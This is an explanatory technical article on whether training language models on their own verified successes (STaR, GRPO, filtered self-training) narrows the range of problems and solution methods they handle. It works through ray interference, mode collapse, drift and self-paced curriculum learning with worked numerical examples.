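# Does training on its own successes narrow what a self-improving model can do?

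## Loops that train a model on its own successes

Developers increasingly train large language models on text the models wrote themselves. In a common version, a model attempts a set of problems, an automatic checker marks each attempt right or wrong, and the model trains on the attempts that passed. The updated model then attempts the problems again. The method suits mathematics and programming best, because the checker can compare an attempt with a known answer or run a suite of tests, without a human grading it.

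Training a model on its own successes is a form of self-improvement. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a loop that runs without continuing human supervision and in which each round builds on the output of earlier rounds. The loop can include outside parts, such as a teacher model or a separate checker, as long as it runs automatically. Most of the research is very new. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, and 74% of them dated from 2026.

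A model in such a loop trains only on problems it solves. Its current ability therefore determines its next training data, which form a self-selected training distribution. Strong skills might get more and more practice while weak ones fade, but the model might just as plausibly work its way up from easy problems to hard ones.

### One round of the loop

1. Sample. The current model writes several attempts at every problem in a fixed set. One attempt is a rollout.
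2. Check. A verifier decides whether each rollout counts as correct. The verifier may be a known answer, a test suite, a majority vote over the model's own answers, or another model.
3. Keep. The correct rollouts go into the training set and the rest go in the bin.
4. Train. The model trains on the kept rollouts and becomes more likely to write text like them.
5. Repeat, with the updated model doing the sampling.

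*Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (Ding, Xi and colleagues, 2024) reduces this loop to a "generate" step and an "improve" step, with a check that returns 0 or 1.

Keeping only correct solutions weights the training data toward problems the model already solves often. Every problem gets the same number of attempts, k, but the success rate p(x), the probability that one rollout on problem x is correct, varies. On average, problem x contributes k·p(x) solutions, so its share of the data is p(x) divided by the sum of the success rates of all the problems. The data also favors the methods the model already uses. If the model usually solves geometry problems with coordinates, most of the kept geometry solutions will use coordinates.

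### Four kinds of loop

The best-known early form of filtered self-training, the plain version just described, is STaR, the "Self-Taught Reasoner". Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples and had it write out its reasoning before each answer. They kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, fine-tuned on it and repeated the process. Each round restarted from the original weights, so earlier rounds affected later ones only through the data. Chen and colleagues still call this recipe the backbone of self-training on reasoning.

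STaR's results are mixed. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the loop reached 10.1% accuracy, against 5.8% for the same model fine-tuned to give answers directly. But the final model had trained on only a quarter of the training problems, because the loop had no correct solution to the rest. Zelikman and colleagues point out that a failed problem gives no training signal, so improvement ends once the model stops solving new ones. Showing the model the answer to a failed problem and asking for reasoning that reached it raised GSM8K accuracy only to 10.7%. On addition, by contrast, the model progressed in stages even without being shown answers, and it generally did badly on sums of n digits until it had become good at n−1.

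Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to prefer one answer over another, and iterative DPO draws new pairs of answers from the updated model each round. In one such system, Self-Rewarding Language Models, the model that writes the answers also judges them. When each pair must contain a correct and an incorrect answer, problems that the model always solves or never solves yield no pairs.

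Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores every rollout and uses the failures too. A common algorithm for it is GRPO, group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each problem the model writes a group of G rollouts, and each rollout i receives a reward r_i. The algorithm then computes an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

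Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while a clipping rule and a penalty limit how much the model changes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO often needs many more samples per problem than related methods because a rollout's advantage depends entirely on the other rollouts for the same problem. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per problem.

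That paper scored rollouts with a learned reward model. In RLVR the reward is usually 1 or 0, as described in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). The formula then simplifies to an advantage of √((1−q)/q) for each correct rollout and −√(q/(1−q)) for each wrong one, where q is the fraction of the group that is correct. If one rollout in eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of about +2.6, and each of the seven failures gets about −0.4. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem in that round.

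GRPO is also on-policy, meaning that it trains on rollouts from the current version of the model. Filtered self-training and DPO can instead sample just once, from the starting model. *DeepSeekMath* compared the two ways of collecting data for filtered training on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They performed about equally early on, but the on-policy version did clearly better later. This is a reason to let the current model's outputs determine the training data, even if that changes the mix of problems.

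In a proposer-solver loop, a proposer model writes problems and a solver model attempts them, though one model can fill both roles. Chen and colleagues class these loops as self-play and note that some start from a base model with no outside data. The training data in these loops depends on both the problems the proposer can write and those the solver can solve.

### Success rate, pass@k and coverage

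A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts can still solve it given enough attempts. The standard measure of this ability is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k rollouts is correct. For a single problem with success rate p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used pass@k to test OpenAI's programming model Codex on 164 hand-written problems. Because putting an observed success rate straight into the pass@k formula gives a biased estimate, they drew n = 200 attempts per problem, counted the c correct ones, and averaged 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k) over the problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. Three example problems from the paper had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With a hundred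 attempts, the model is almost certain to solve the first two and has about a 39% chance of solving the third.

Coverage is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in many attempts, in practice pass@k at large k. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that coverage kept rising with the number of samples over four orders of magnitude. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, one model's coverage rose from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250. Coverage is most informative where a model cannot reach the correct answer by luck. On a multiple-choice question with five options, random guessing gives a pass@20 of about 99%.

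These measures help distinguish two kinds of narrowing. In narrowing across problems, hard problems make up less of the training data, or the model can no longer solve them. In narrowing within a problem, the model still solves it, but in fewer ways. Pass@k at large k can detect problems the model can no longer solve, but not methods it has stopped using. A model that used to solve a problem sometimes with algebra and sometimes with a diagram, and now uses only algebra, may have the same success rate as before.

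### Four problems, eight rollouts each

Suppose a training set holds four problems, with success rates of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, and the model makes eight attempts at each.

| Success rate | Expected correct rollouts | Share of kept data | Chance of no correct rollout | Chance of both right and wrong rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.2 | 60% | about 0% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 33% | 0.4% | 99% |
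| 0.1 | 0.8 | 7% | 43% | 57% |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.7% | 92% | 8% |

Each problem received a quarter of the attempts. In filtered self-training, the easiest problem supplies 60% of the expected data and the hardest 0.7%, a ratio of 90 to 1. The hardest problem supplies nothing in 92% of rounds. The last column matters for GRPO, and for DPO with pairs built on correctness, because both need a mixture of right and wrong rollouts. Under these two methods, the problem with a 0.9 success rate is as likely to drop out as the one with a 0.1 success rate, so the bias towards easy problems is weaker. The problem with a 0.01 success rate rarely contributes to training under any of the methods.

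The imbalance described so far occurs within one round and may not grow over later rounds. A problem's share of the successes grows when its success rate rises by a larger factor than the sum of all the rates. If training moved the four rates to 0.95, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.05, the hardest problem's share would rise from 0.7% to 2.5%. If it moved them to 0.98, 0.6, 0.08 and 0.005, that share would fall to 0.3%. Which case occurs depends on how far practice on easy problems carries over to hard ones.

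The example also shows why coverage should be measured with a large k. If the model could no longer solve the hardest problem, its average success on a single attempt would fall from 37.75% to 37.5%, a drop that would be hard to detect on an ordinary benchmark, but its average pass@100 would fall from 91% to 75%.

### How this differs from model collapse

The gradual loss of weak skills resembles model collapse, a better-known problem with a different cause. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, use the term for what happens when each generation of a model trains indiscriminately on the output of earlier ones. Rare events disappear first, because an event with a probability below 1/M appears less than once on average in M training samples, and a generation trained without it cannot pass it on. They fine-tuned a small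 language model on Wikipedia text and then repeatedly on its own continuations. Its perplexity on the real text, a measure of how badly it predicts that text, rose from 20 to 28. When they kept 10% of the original data in each generation, the loss was minor.

Larger models also get worse when trained on their own text. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters for three rounds on their own raw text. With text generated from an empty prompt, average benchmark scores fell from 59.9 to 58.6 for the smaller model and from 65.3 to 63.6 for the larger one. Filtering the smaller model's text by the model's own perplexity scores did not help. They argue that where self-improvement does work, it is probably because people have built outside information into the pipeline.

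An answer key is this kind of outside information. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed retraining in which an external verifier accepts or rejects each sample. In their linear-regression model, this check can make the learner improve when it would otherwise get worse. In the long run, though, the learner converges to the knowledge encoded in the verifier, so if the verifier is biased, the gains level off or reverse. They also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then on its own filtered output. After 40 rounds, its digits looked about as good as those of a generator trained on the full set of 60,000. Without the filter, the images degraded severely.

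Training only on checked solutions protects correctness but can still reduce variety. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves that repeated retraining on outputs selected by a reward converges to the starting distribution restricted to the highest-reward outputs. For one problem with a right-or-wrong reward, this implies that wrong solutions disappear while correct ones keep their original proportions to one another, so the filter does not narrow the ways of solving the problem. But the theorem assumes unlimited samples and a model that can fit any distribution. With eight rollouts, a correct method that the model uses once in a hundred attempts will usually be missing from the data, just as rare events go missing in model collapse.

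A verifier that favours some good outputs over others does more harm. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, studied selection by closeness to a partial reference. In their Gaussian model, this selection reduces variety to zero even when all the earlier data stay in the training set, which otherwise prevents collapse. The result is more relevant to loops in which another model checks the outputs, because an answer key treats every correct solution alike.

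### Three answers

One view is that the loop compounds its own bias. Strong skills supply most of the data, so training strengthens them further while the model falls behind on hard problems. Progress on one task may even hold back another that shares the same parameters, a pattern known as ray interference. The opposing view is that the loop provides a useful curriculum. The problems a model sometimes solves are the ones it is ready to learn, and mastering them brings harder ones within reach, as happened when STaR was used to teach addition. A third view is that the loop only makes the model more reliable at giving answers it could already find. *DeepSeekMath* reported an early sign of this, since reinforcement learning improved the majority vote over K rollouts but not pass@K.

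These answers imply different outcomes for the problems a model rarely solves. If bias compounds, success rates on them should stagnate or fall over successive rounds. If the loop works as a curriculum, those rates should rise, and the model should begin to solve problems that the starting model could not solve in any practical number of attempts. If the loop only concentrates probability on solutions the model can already find, single-attempt accuracy should rise while coverage at large k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, stays the same.

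## The case that such loops favour what the model already does well

Strong skills gain from self-training because they supply most of the data. That doesn't explain why weak skills suffer, since practice on algebra might leave geometry unchanged or even improve it. Two derivations, both on models small enough to solve exactly, show how training can narrow a model. In one, two tasks share a parameter, and training narrows the range of problems the model does well on. In the other, two correct answers to a single problem compete for probability, and training narrows the range of answers the model gives to it.

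### Two tasks that share a parameter

In *Ray Interference* (2019), Schaul, Borsa and colleagues investigated why reinforcement learning can stall for long stretches. Their simplest example is a contextual bandit, where the learner sees a context, picks one action and immediately receives a reward. It has two contexts and two actions. Action 1 is right in context 1 and action 2 is right in context 2, so the contexts are like two problems with opposite answers. The learner picks at random according to its current probabilities. After a right choice it adjusts its parameters to make that choice more likely, and after a wrong one it changes nothing. This is a simple form of filtered self-training, with one small update per round.

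The learner has three parameters. Two of them, θ1 and θ2, affect one context each, while θ3 is a shared bias towards action 1 in both contexts. With σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), the success rates on the two tasks are

J1 = σ(θ1 + θ3)

J2 = σ(θ2 − θ3)

Raising the shared bias helps in context 1 and hurts in context 2, hence the opposite signs. The gradient of a success rate is the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest:

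∇J1 = J1(1 − J1) · (1, 0, 1)

∇J2 = J2(1 − J2) · (0, 1, −1)

Schaul and colleagues measure interference between two tasks by the cosine of the angle between their gradients. If the cosine is positive, a step that helps one task also helps the other. If it is zero, the tasks do not affect each other, and if it is negative, progress on one harms the other. The vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1) have a dot product of −1 and each has length √2, so the cosine is −1/2 whatever the success rates are.

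If the learner follows the sum of the two gradients in very small steps, averaging over all the choices it might make, the success rates change as follows:

dJ1/dt = 2·[J1(1 − J1)]² − J1(1 − J1)·J2(1 − J2)

dJ2/dt = 2·[J2(1 − J2)]² − J1(1 − J1)·J2(1 − J2)

The first term on each line is the benefit a task gets from its own training. The second is the damage from the shared bias, and it is the same for both tasks. A task with a small J(1 − J) gets little benefit, because the first term contains the square of that quantity, but the damage is not reduced.

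Suppose a learner succeeds half the time on task 1 (J1 = 0.5) and one time in twenty on task 2 (J2 = 0.05). Then J1(1 − J1) is 0.25 and J2(1 − J2) is 0.0475, and the shared damage, which is subtracted from each task's gain, is their product, about 0.012. Task 1 gains 0.125 from its own training, so its success rate rises at about 0.113. Task 2 gains only 0.0045, so its success rate falls at about 0.007, even though the learner sees both contexts equally often and is rewarded for every success on either task.

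Schaul and colleagues call this a winner-take-all region, a set of starting points from which one task improves while every other task stalls or declines. Task 2 stalls or declines whenever J2(1 − J2) is less than half of J1(1 − J1). If J1 is 0.5, this happens for any J2 below about 0.146. When both success rates are close to zero, the condition simplifies to one rate being more than twice the other. If a learner starts near zero on both tasks, and the angle of its starting point (J1, J2) is uniformly distributed, it has about a 59% chance of starting in such a region.

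The task with a success rate nearer to 50% has the advantage, because J(1 − J) peaks at a success rate of 0.5. This can be the task the model does less well: if task 1 stood at 0.99 and task 2 at 0.5, task 1 would slip, though only slightly. The bias towards existing strengths is therefore worst early on, when most success rates are low and the model's best tasks still have plenty of room to improve.

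### The effect of generating one's own data

A shared parameter alone doesn't produce this pattern. Suppose a teacher shows the learner the right action in each context, as in ordinary supervised learning. The cosine between the gradients is still −1/2, but both tasks now improve at the same starting point. The table gives the rates of change at J1 = 0.5 and J2 = 0.05 for three versions of the learner.

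| Version | Change in J1 | Change in J2 |
|---|---|---|
| Own data, shared bias | +0.113 | −0.007 |
| Own data, no shared bias | +0.063 | +0.002 |
| Teacher's answers, shared bias | +0.013 | +0.067 |

The signs of the results matter more than their sizes, because a teacher gives more signal per example. The weak task improves slowly without the shared bias, and it improves faster than the strong task when there is a teacher.

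If a task's success rate is u, a learner with a teacher gets an update proportional to 1 − u, so the tasks with the most left to learn get the largest updates. A learner that generates its own data finds the right action only a fraction u of the time and learns nothing from its other attempts, so its average update is proportional to u(1 − u). The extra factor of u is the same success rate that makes problem x's share of the filtered data proportional to p(x). It shrinks the signal from tasks the learner rarely solves and removes it when the success rate is zero.

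GRPO reduces the effect by dividing each rollout's advantage by the standard deviation of rewards in its group. With very large groups, this replaces u(1 − u) with its square root. In the example, the success rate below which task 2 declines drops from 0.146 to 0.067, so a task at 0.05 would still decline. With ordinary group sizes, the correction fails on tasks the model rarely solves, where it would help most. If the success rate u is far below 1/G, where G is the group size, most groups contain no correct rollout, and the average update is again proportional to u.

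### Why the weak task recovers, slowly

The equations have four points at which learning stops, one for each combination of success rates of 0 and 1. Only the point where both rates are 1 is stable. The two points where one rate is 1 and the other is 0 are saddle points, which attract the learner from some directions and repel it in others. A learner near one of them eventually leaves, because even a tiny success rate on the weaker task grows, but it grows very slowly. Once task 1 is nearly perfect, the success rate on task 2, J2, rises at roughly 2·J2², so halving J2 cuts the speed to a quarter.

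Solved forward from J1 = 0.5 and J2 = 0.05, the equations show J2 falling to about 0.02 and turning upward only after J1 has passed 0.95. J2 takes about twice as long to climb back to 0.05 as it took to fall, then rises faster and approaches 1. In this model, interference delays learning of the weak task but doesn't prevent it.

Schaul and colleagues estimated that half of the learners starting at a combined success rate of 0.2 over the two tasks hit a plateau flat enough to make learning about ten times slower than necessary. Flat plateaus were more likely when the starting success rates were more unequal. Schaul and colleagues then removed the two ingredients one at a time, and either change eliminated the problem. Giving each task its own network or its own table of parameters removed the interference. Choosing actions uniformly at random, or training directly on the right answers, broke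 the link between present ability and future data.

Random exploration works much better in the bandit than it would for a language model. A random action in the bandit is correct half the time, while random text almost never solves a mathematics problem. Separate networks would also prevent one skill from helping another, which is a large part of why people train a single model on many tasks.

More tasks made the delays worse. In runs with eight tasks that all interfered with one another, the learner typically mastered about three before its first plateau, then picked up most of the rest one at a time, with each plateau exponentially longer than the one before. Schaul and colleagues suggest two reasons. The last tasks have been pushed down the longest, so they start from the lowest success rates. Any step that helps a new task may also damage the old ones, which then dominate the next update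 and undo most of the change. The researchers also warn that choosing tasks by recent learning progress would amplify the winner-take-all pattern.

The guarantee that the model eventually masters every task is weaker in practice, because the equations describe average updates, as if the learner could draw unlimited samples. A loop that makes eight attempts at a problem with a success rate of 0.02 gets no correct rollout in about 85% of rounds. Training also stops when the budget runs out, and a model stopped in the middle of a plateau looks much like one that has permanently lost the skill. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) supports the view that skills are delayed rather than lost, using a different theory in which tasks are chains of increasing length. Learning passes smoothly from shorter to longer chains when each length is a moderate multiple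 of the previous one, but very large jumps produce plateaus between them.

For language models, the weakest premise is the negative cosine. Two contexts with a common bias and opposite answers will conflict, but two algebra problems may need the same technique. Schaul and colleagues note that learning one task can help with others, and that some deep reinforcement learning on many tasks shows no visible plateaus. Experiments on language models suggest that the relation between the problems matters. In *POPE* (2026), progress on a hard problem stagnated when the model also trained on an unrelated easy problem, but sped up slightly when the easy problem was closely related. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that mixed training improved easy problems far more than hard ones.

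### Two correct answers to one problem

A model's range of answers can narrow even when it trains on a single problem. Suppose the model gives every possible answer its own adjustable score, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. This is a tabular policy, because changing one answer's score affects the other answers' probabilities only by way of that fixed total. An "answer" here can stand for a whole method of solution. Let J be the success rate, which is the total probability of all the correct answers.

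Gradient ascent on J changes the score of a correct answer i at a rate of p_i(1 − J), where p_i is that answer's probability. The factor p_i appears because the model credits an answer only when it produces it. Subtracting the rates for two correct answers gives the change in the log of their ratio:

d/dt log(p1/p2) = (p1 − p2)(1 − J)

Both answers earn the same reward, but the ratio of their probabilities shifts towards the more common one. With p1 = 0.3, p2 = 0.1 and no other correct answers, J is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 and the log-ratio grows at a rate of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

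Suppose the remaining probability of 0.6 sits on a single wrong answer. Both correct answers then become more likely, the common one at a rate of 0.079 and the rare one at 0.014. The ratio of the common answer to the rare one rises from 3 to 1 at the start to 8 to 1 when the success rate reaches 90%, and to about 24 to 1 at 99%. Accuracy improves throughout, so a test that counts correct answers would not detect this growing imbalance.

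In the tabular model, a weak task recovers with time, and the model can reach a success rate of 1 on both tasks at once. Two answers to the same problem, however, can't both have a probability of 1. Once every answer the model gives is correct, the reward is as high as it can be, so no training signal is left to bring the rarer method back.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general version of the formula for any pair of outcomes and any rewards. They conclude that collapse onto a few outcomes is inevitable even without sampling noise, and say the ratio grows exponentially. Exponential growth is too strong a claim for equally rewarded answers, because the factor 1 − J shrinks as training succeeds. Late in the example above, the ratio grows only as the square root of training time. A training run that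 stops at a reasonable point ends with a lopsided mixture of methods rather than a single method.

GRPO also tends to favour the correct method that the model already uses most. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) shows that, for two correct methods with probabilities p1 and p2, the expected change in their log-ratio is proportional to A⁺(p1 − p2), where A⁺ is the advantage shared by all correct rollouts in the group. *Rate or Fate* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to any number of correct methods. A method gains share only if its fraction of the correct solutions exceeds the sum of the squares of all the methods' fractions. With three methods at 50%, 30% and 20%, that threshold is 38%, so only the leading method gains.

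### Does the objective cause the narrowing?

The preference for more common correct answers comes from how training increases the reward, not from the goal of maximizing it. Lochab and colleagues point out that a model that always uses one correct method scores as well as one that spreads its probability over all the correct methods.

This effect disappears if each update maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current distribution, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Rad and colleagues show that such an update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. If the probability of the common method rises from 0.3 to 0.6, that of the rare one rises from 0.1 to 0.2, and the ratio stays at 3 to 1. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, prove a matching result for the ideal update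 under a closely related penalty.

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves that a correct solution gains probability in proportion to the probability it started with, and calls this a reinforcement bias. But proportional gains leave the ratios between correct solutions unchanged, so a common solution gains more in absolute terms without increasing its share of the correct solutions.

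Language models fit neither idealization exactly. They have no separate score for each complete solution, and their optimizers adjust weights that affect every answer at once, without solving for the ideal KL step. The two-answer formula therefore describes a tendency, and only experiments can show how strong it is. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) tracked the probabilities of individual tokens, the word pieces a model writes, during GRPO training. The sampled token was increasingly often the model's most probable one, a shift in the direction the formula predicts. This doesn't show that the model used fewer methods, because a model can become more predictable token by token while still using several.

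### Imitating every correct sample

Filtered self-training can avoid shifting towards the more common answer if the model closely fits the collected solutions. The filter leaves the correct answers to a question in their original proportions, as in the theorem of Ferbach and colleagues. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) also derives this property.

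In the example with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, the common method produces on average three quarters of the correct samples, and the rare method produces the rest. A model that reproduces this data exactly uses the two methods with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, which preserves the original 3 to 1 ratio. Reinforcement learning reaches the same accuracy with a far more lopsided mix of the two methods.

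Preserving the ratio requires a close fit to the filtered data. Huang and colleagues show that, for a given problem, the first small step towards that data has the same direction as a reinforcement learning step, so it also favours the more common method. With small steps towards a fixed set of filtered solutions, the ratio in the example first climbs from 3 to 1 to just over 4 to 1, at a success rate of about 80%, and returns to 3 to 1 only as the fit becomes complete. A loop that takes one small step and then draws fresh samples never reaches the stage where the ratio falls, so it behaves like reinforcement learning.

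Even a perfect fit leaves chance. A batch of correct solutions rarely contains the methods in exactly the model's proportions, and the next model inherits whatever proportions the batch happened to have. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves that repeated refitting of this kind, in a simple model that treats words as independent draws, is the Wright–Fisher process from population genetics, in which each generation is a random sample of the last. Applied to solution methods, it says that if a method makes up a share s of the correct solutions and the loop keeps M of them, then

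- the expected share in the next round is still s;
- the variance of that share is s(1 − s)/M;
- the chance that the method disappears from the batch is (1 − s)^M.

The rare method's share of correct solutions, s, is 0.25. Eight rollouts at a success rate of 0.4 yield about three correct solutions, and the chance that none of the three uses the rare method is 42%. With 64 rollouts there are about 26 correct solutions, and the chance falls to 0.06%.

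Over many rounds these fluctuations add up. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) calculates that each round removes, on average, 1/M of the remaining variety, where M is the number of solutions per round. With 26 solutions per round, half the variety is gone after about 18 rounds, and with three, a third is lost each round. If the batch size stays fixed, the process ends with one method, but not necessarily the one that was most common at the start. Since a method's expected share never changes, one that starts at 25% ends up as the only one in 25% of runs. Under the reinforcement learning formula, by contrast, the rarer method always loses. Repeating a training run several times and comparing which methods survive could help distinguish the two mechanisms.

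Neural networks don't follow the Wright–Fisher process exactly. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026), small trained networks gave some probability to items missing from their training sample. They therefore lost variety more slowly than pure drift would predict, but they also retained some spurious items. In a language model, a method that works on thousands of problems is further protected because it has thousands of chances to appear in each round's data, so drift should be most dangerous to methods that suit only a handful of problems.

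### Reinforcement learning with finite groups

In reinforcement learning, the two-answer formula predicts no change when two correct methods are equally likely. But this balance is unstable, because a group of rollouts may happen to contain one method more often than the other, and the update then makes that method more likely. Since the gradient favours the more common method, it then widens the gap.

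Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, tested this with a simulated policy over 300 possible responses. Two sets of 20 responses represented two correct methods with equal starting probabilities and equal rewards. With groups of 8, 16 or 32 rollouts, the methods' probabilities drifted apart, and smaller groups generally produced larger gaps. With unlimited samples, the probabilities stayed equal. Lochab and colleagues got a similar result in their own small simulation, where correct answers started out equally likely but an arbitrary one came to dominate.

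In a second experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether a method can recover after it becomes rare. They varied the relative size of the two methods and counted a method as under-sampled once a group contained fewer than one example of it on average. In 832 of 900 runs, at least one method became under-sampled within 1,000 training steps. Only 2.6% of those runs recovered within the next 200 updates, so Li and colleagues propose replaying stored solutions. Some methods might have recovered later, but the median method was close to zero by the end of the 200 updates. The runs also included a mild KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which didn't stop methods from being lost.

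Larger groups of samples prevent accidental losses of probability among correct answers, but they don't remove the more common method's advantage. In simulations for *BroRL* (2025), small groups caused some correct answers to lose probability during training. With very large groups, every correct answer gained probability. But an answer can gain probability and still lose share, as the rare method does when it grows at 0.014 while the more common one grows at 0.079.

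Chance can make a model's outputs less varied even when training doesn't reward some outputs over others. Huang and colleagues analysed a model that trains on all its own outputs, right or wrong. Its parameters don't change on average, but under a mathematical condition on the updates, its expected entropy, a measure of how spread out its outputs are, falls. They then reversed the sign of the updates, so that training made every sampled output less likely. Training now penalised common outputs most, which should spread the probabilities out. Their theory still predicted that average entropy would fall, through rare but large drops, and such drops appeared in the experiment. The common explanation that models simply reinforce whatever they produce most often can't account for that result.

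Entropy is an imperfect measure of lost methods, however. In the language models that Huang and colleagues trained, wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. A model's entropy therefore falls when it makes fewer mistakes, even if its mix of correct solutions stays the same. Measuring entropy only among correct solutions separates the loss of methods from the loss of errors.

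## The case that success rate is a good guide to what to learn next

A model in a self-improvement loop at first mostly practises what it can already do. If that practice also raises its success rate on harder problems, it may learn to solve them in rough order of difficulty, as happened with addition in STaR.

Curriculum learning, an old idea in machine learning, means training a model on easy examples first and adding harder ones later. This can keep the model from settling early into a poor solution. But someone has to rank the examples, and one that looks easy to a person may be hard for the model. *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models* (Kumar, Packer and Koller, 2010) replaced the human ranking with one based on the model's own errors.

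### Self-paced learning

The method trains a model with parameters w on a set of labelled examples. Example i has a loss f_i(w), which is small when the model predicts the right label easily, and a switch v_i, which is 1 if the example is in use and 0 if it is not. Training chooses the parameters and the switches together, to minimize

r(w) + Σ v_i·f_i(w) − λ·Σ v_i

Here r(w) is a standard regularization term and λ is a threshold, which Kumar and colleagues write as 1/K. Including example i adds its loss f_i minus λ to the total, so for given parameters the total is lowest when the model uses exactly the examples with losses below λ. The algorithm alternates between choosing examples and refitting the model to them. It then raises the threshold, by a factor of 1.3 each round in the experiments, until every example is in use.

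Suppose five examples have losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.1 and 2.5, and the threshold starts at 0.7. The first three examples are included and add −0.6, −0.4 and −0.1 to the total. The fourth would add 0.4 and the fifth 1.8, so both are left out. If the losses never changed, the fourth example would enter in round 3, when the threshold reaches 1.18, and the fifth in round 6, when it reaches 2.60.

The losses do change as the model learns. Practice on the first three examples might lower the fourth one's loss to 0.8, so that it enters a round earlier, and might raise the fifth one's loss to 4, so that it enters in round 8 instead of round 6. Interference between examples can therefore delay a hard example, but the threshold keeps rising until that example is included.

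Kumar and colleagues tried self-paced learning on four tasks, and its benefits were uneven. One task was to work out which noun phrases in a document refer to the same thing. Self-paced learning reached a significantly better value of the training objective than the standard algorithm in 11 of 40 experiments, and a significantly worse one in one. Another task was to predict whether a DNA sequence binds to a given protein. The test error changed by at most 0.6 percentage points for four of the five proteins. For the fifth, the standard algorithm had got stuck in a bad solution, and self-paced learning cut the error from 35.4% to 30.8%.

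### What happens if the threshold stops rising

Meng, Zhao and Jiang (2015), in *What Objective Does Self-paced Learning Indeed Optimize?*, worked out what self-paced learning minimizes at a fixed threshold λ. An example with a loss f below λ contributes f − λ to the total, and any other example contributes nothing. Apart from a constant, each example therefore contributes min(f, λ), its ordinary loss capped at λ.

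With the threshold at 0.7, the five losses in the example count as 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7. The hardest example would count as 0.7 whether its loss were 2.5 or 250. A small improvement on it doesn't change that value, so its gradient is zero and it has no influence on the model.

Meng and colleagues present ignoring high-loss examples as an advantage, because mislabelled examples usually have high losses and excluding them makes a method robust to bad data. But correctly labelled examples that are difficult also have high losses, so the threshold excludes them too. Self-paced learning can tolerate this only because the threshold changes during training.

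### Easy examples that are all alike

Selecting by loss alone can also fill the training set with near-duplicates. Once a model has learned a few examples of one kind, others of that kind have low losses too, so they are selected next. *Self-Paced Learning with Diversity* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with video clips of rock climbing. The four easiest clips, with losses of 0.05, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.13, all show outdoor bouldering. The easiest clip of climbing on snowy mountains has a loss of 0.15, and the easiest on an artificial wall 0.17. A loss threshold of 0.135 would select only the four bouldering clips.

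Their remedy divides the examples into groups and adds a bonus for spreading the selection across them. The bonus is γ times the sum, over all groups, of the square root of the number of examples selected from the group. Square roots grow ever more slowly, so the first example from a group earns a bonus of γ, the second only 0.41γ and the third 0.32γ. In general the i-th easiest example in its group enters if its loss is below

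λ + γ/(√i + √(i−1))

With λ = 0.03 and γ = 0.15, the threshold is 0.18 for the easiest clip in each group and 0.09 for the second easiest. The selection is now one clip of each kind of climbing. Jiang and colleagues warn against dropping the easiness term, because with λ at zero the selection in their example includes a video of a bear climbing a rock.

They compared self-paced learning, with and without groups, to ordinary training on detecting events in about 25,000 internet videos, with ten positive training examples per event. Scores are mean average precision, a measure of ranking quality, out of 100. Ordinary training scored 8.3. Over ten runs from random starting points, self-paced learning averaged 8.6 and the grouped version averaged 9.8, with best runs of 9.6 and 12.1. On Hollywood2, a set of film clips showing human actions, ordinary training scored 58.2, self-paced learning 63.7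 and the grouped version 66.7. For birthday parties, plain self-paced learning kept selecting indoor scenes after starting with one, while the grouped version selected both indoor and outdoor parties.

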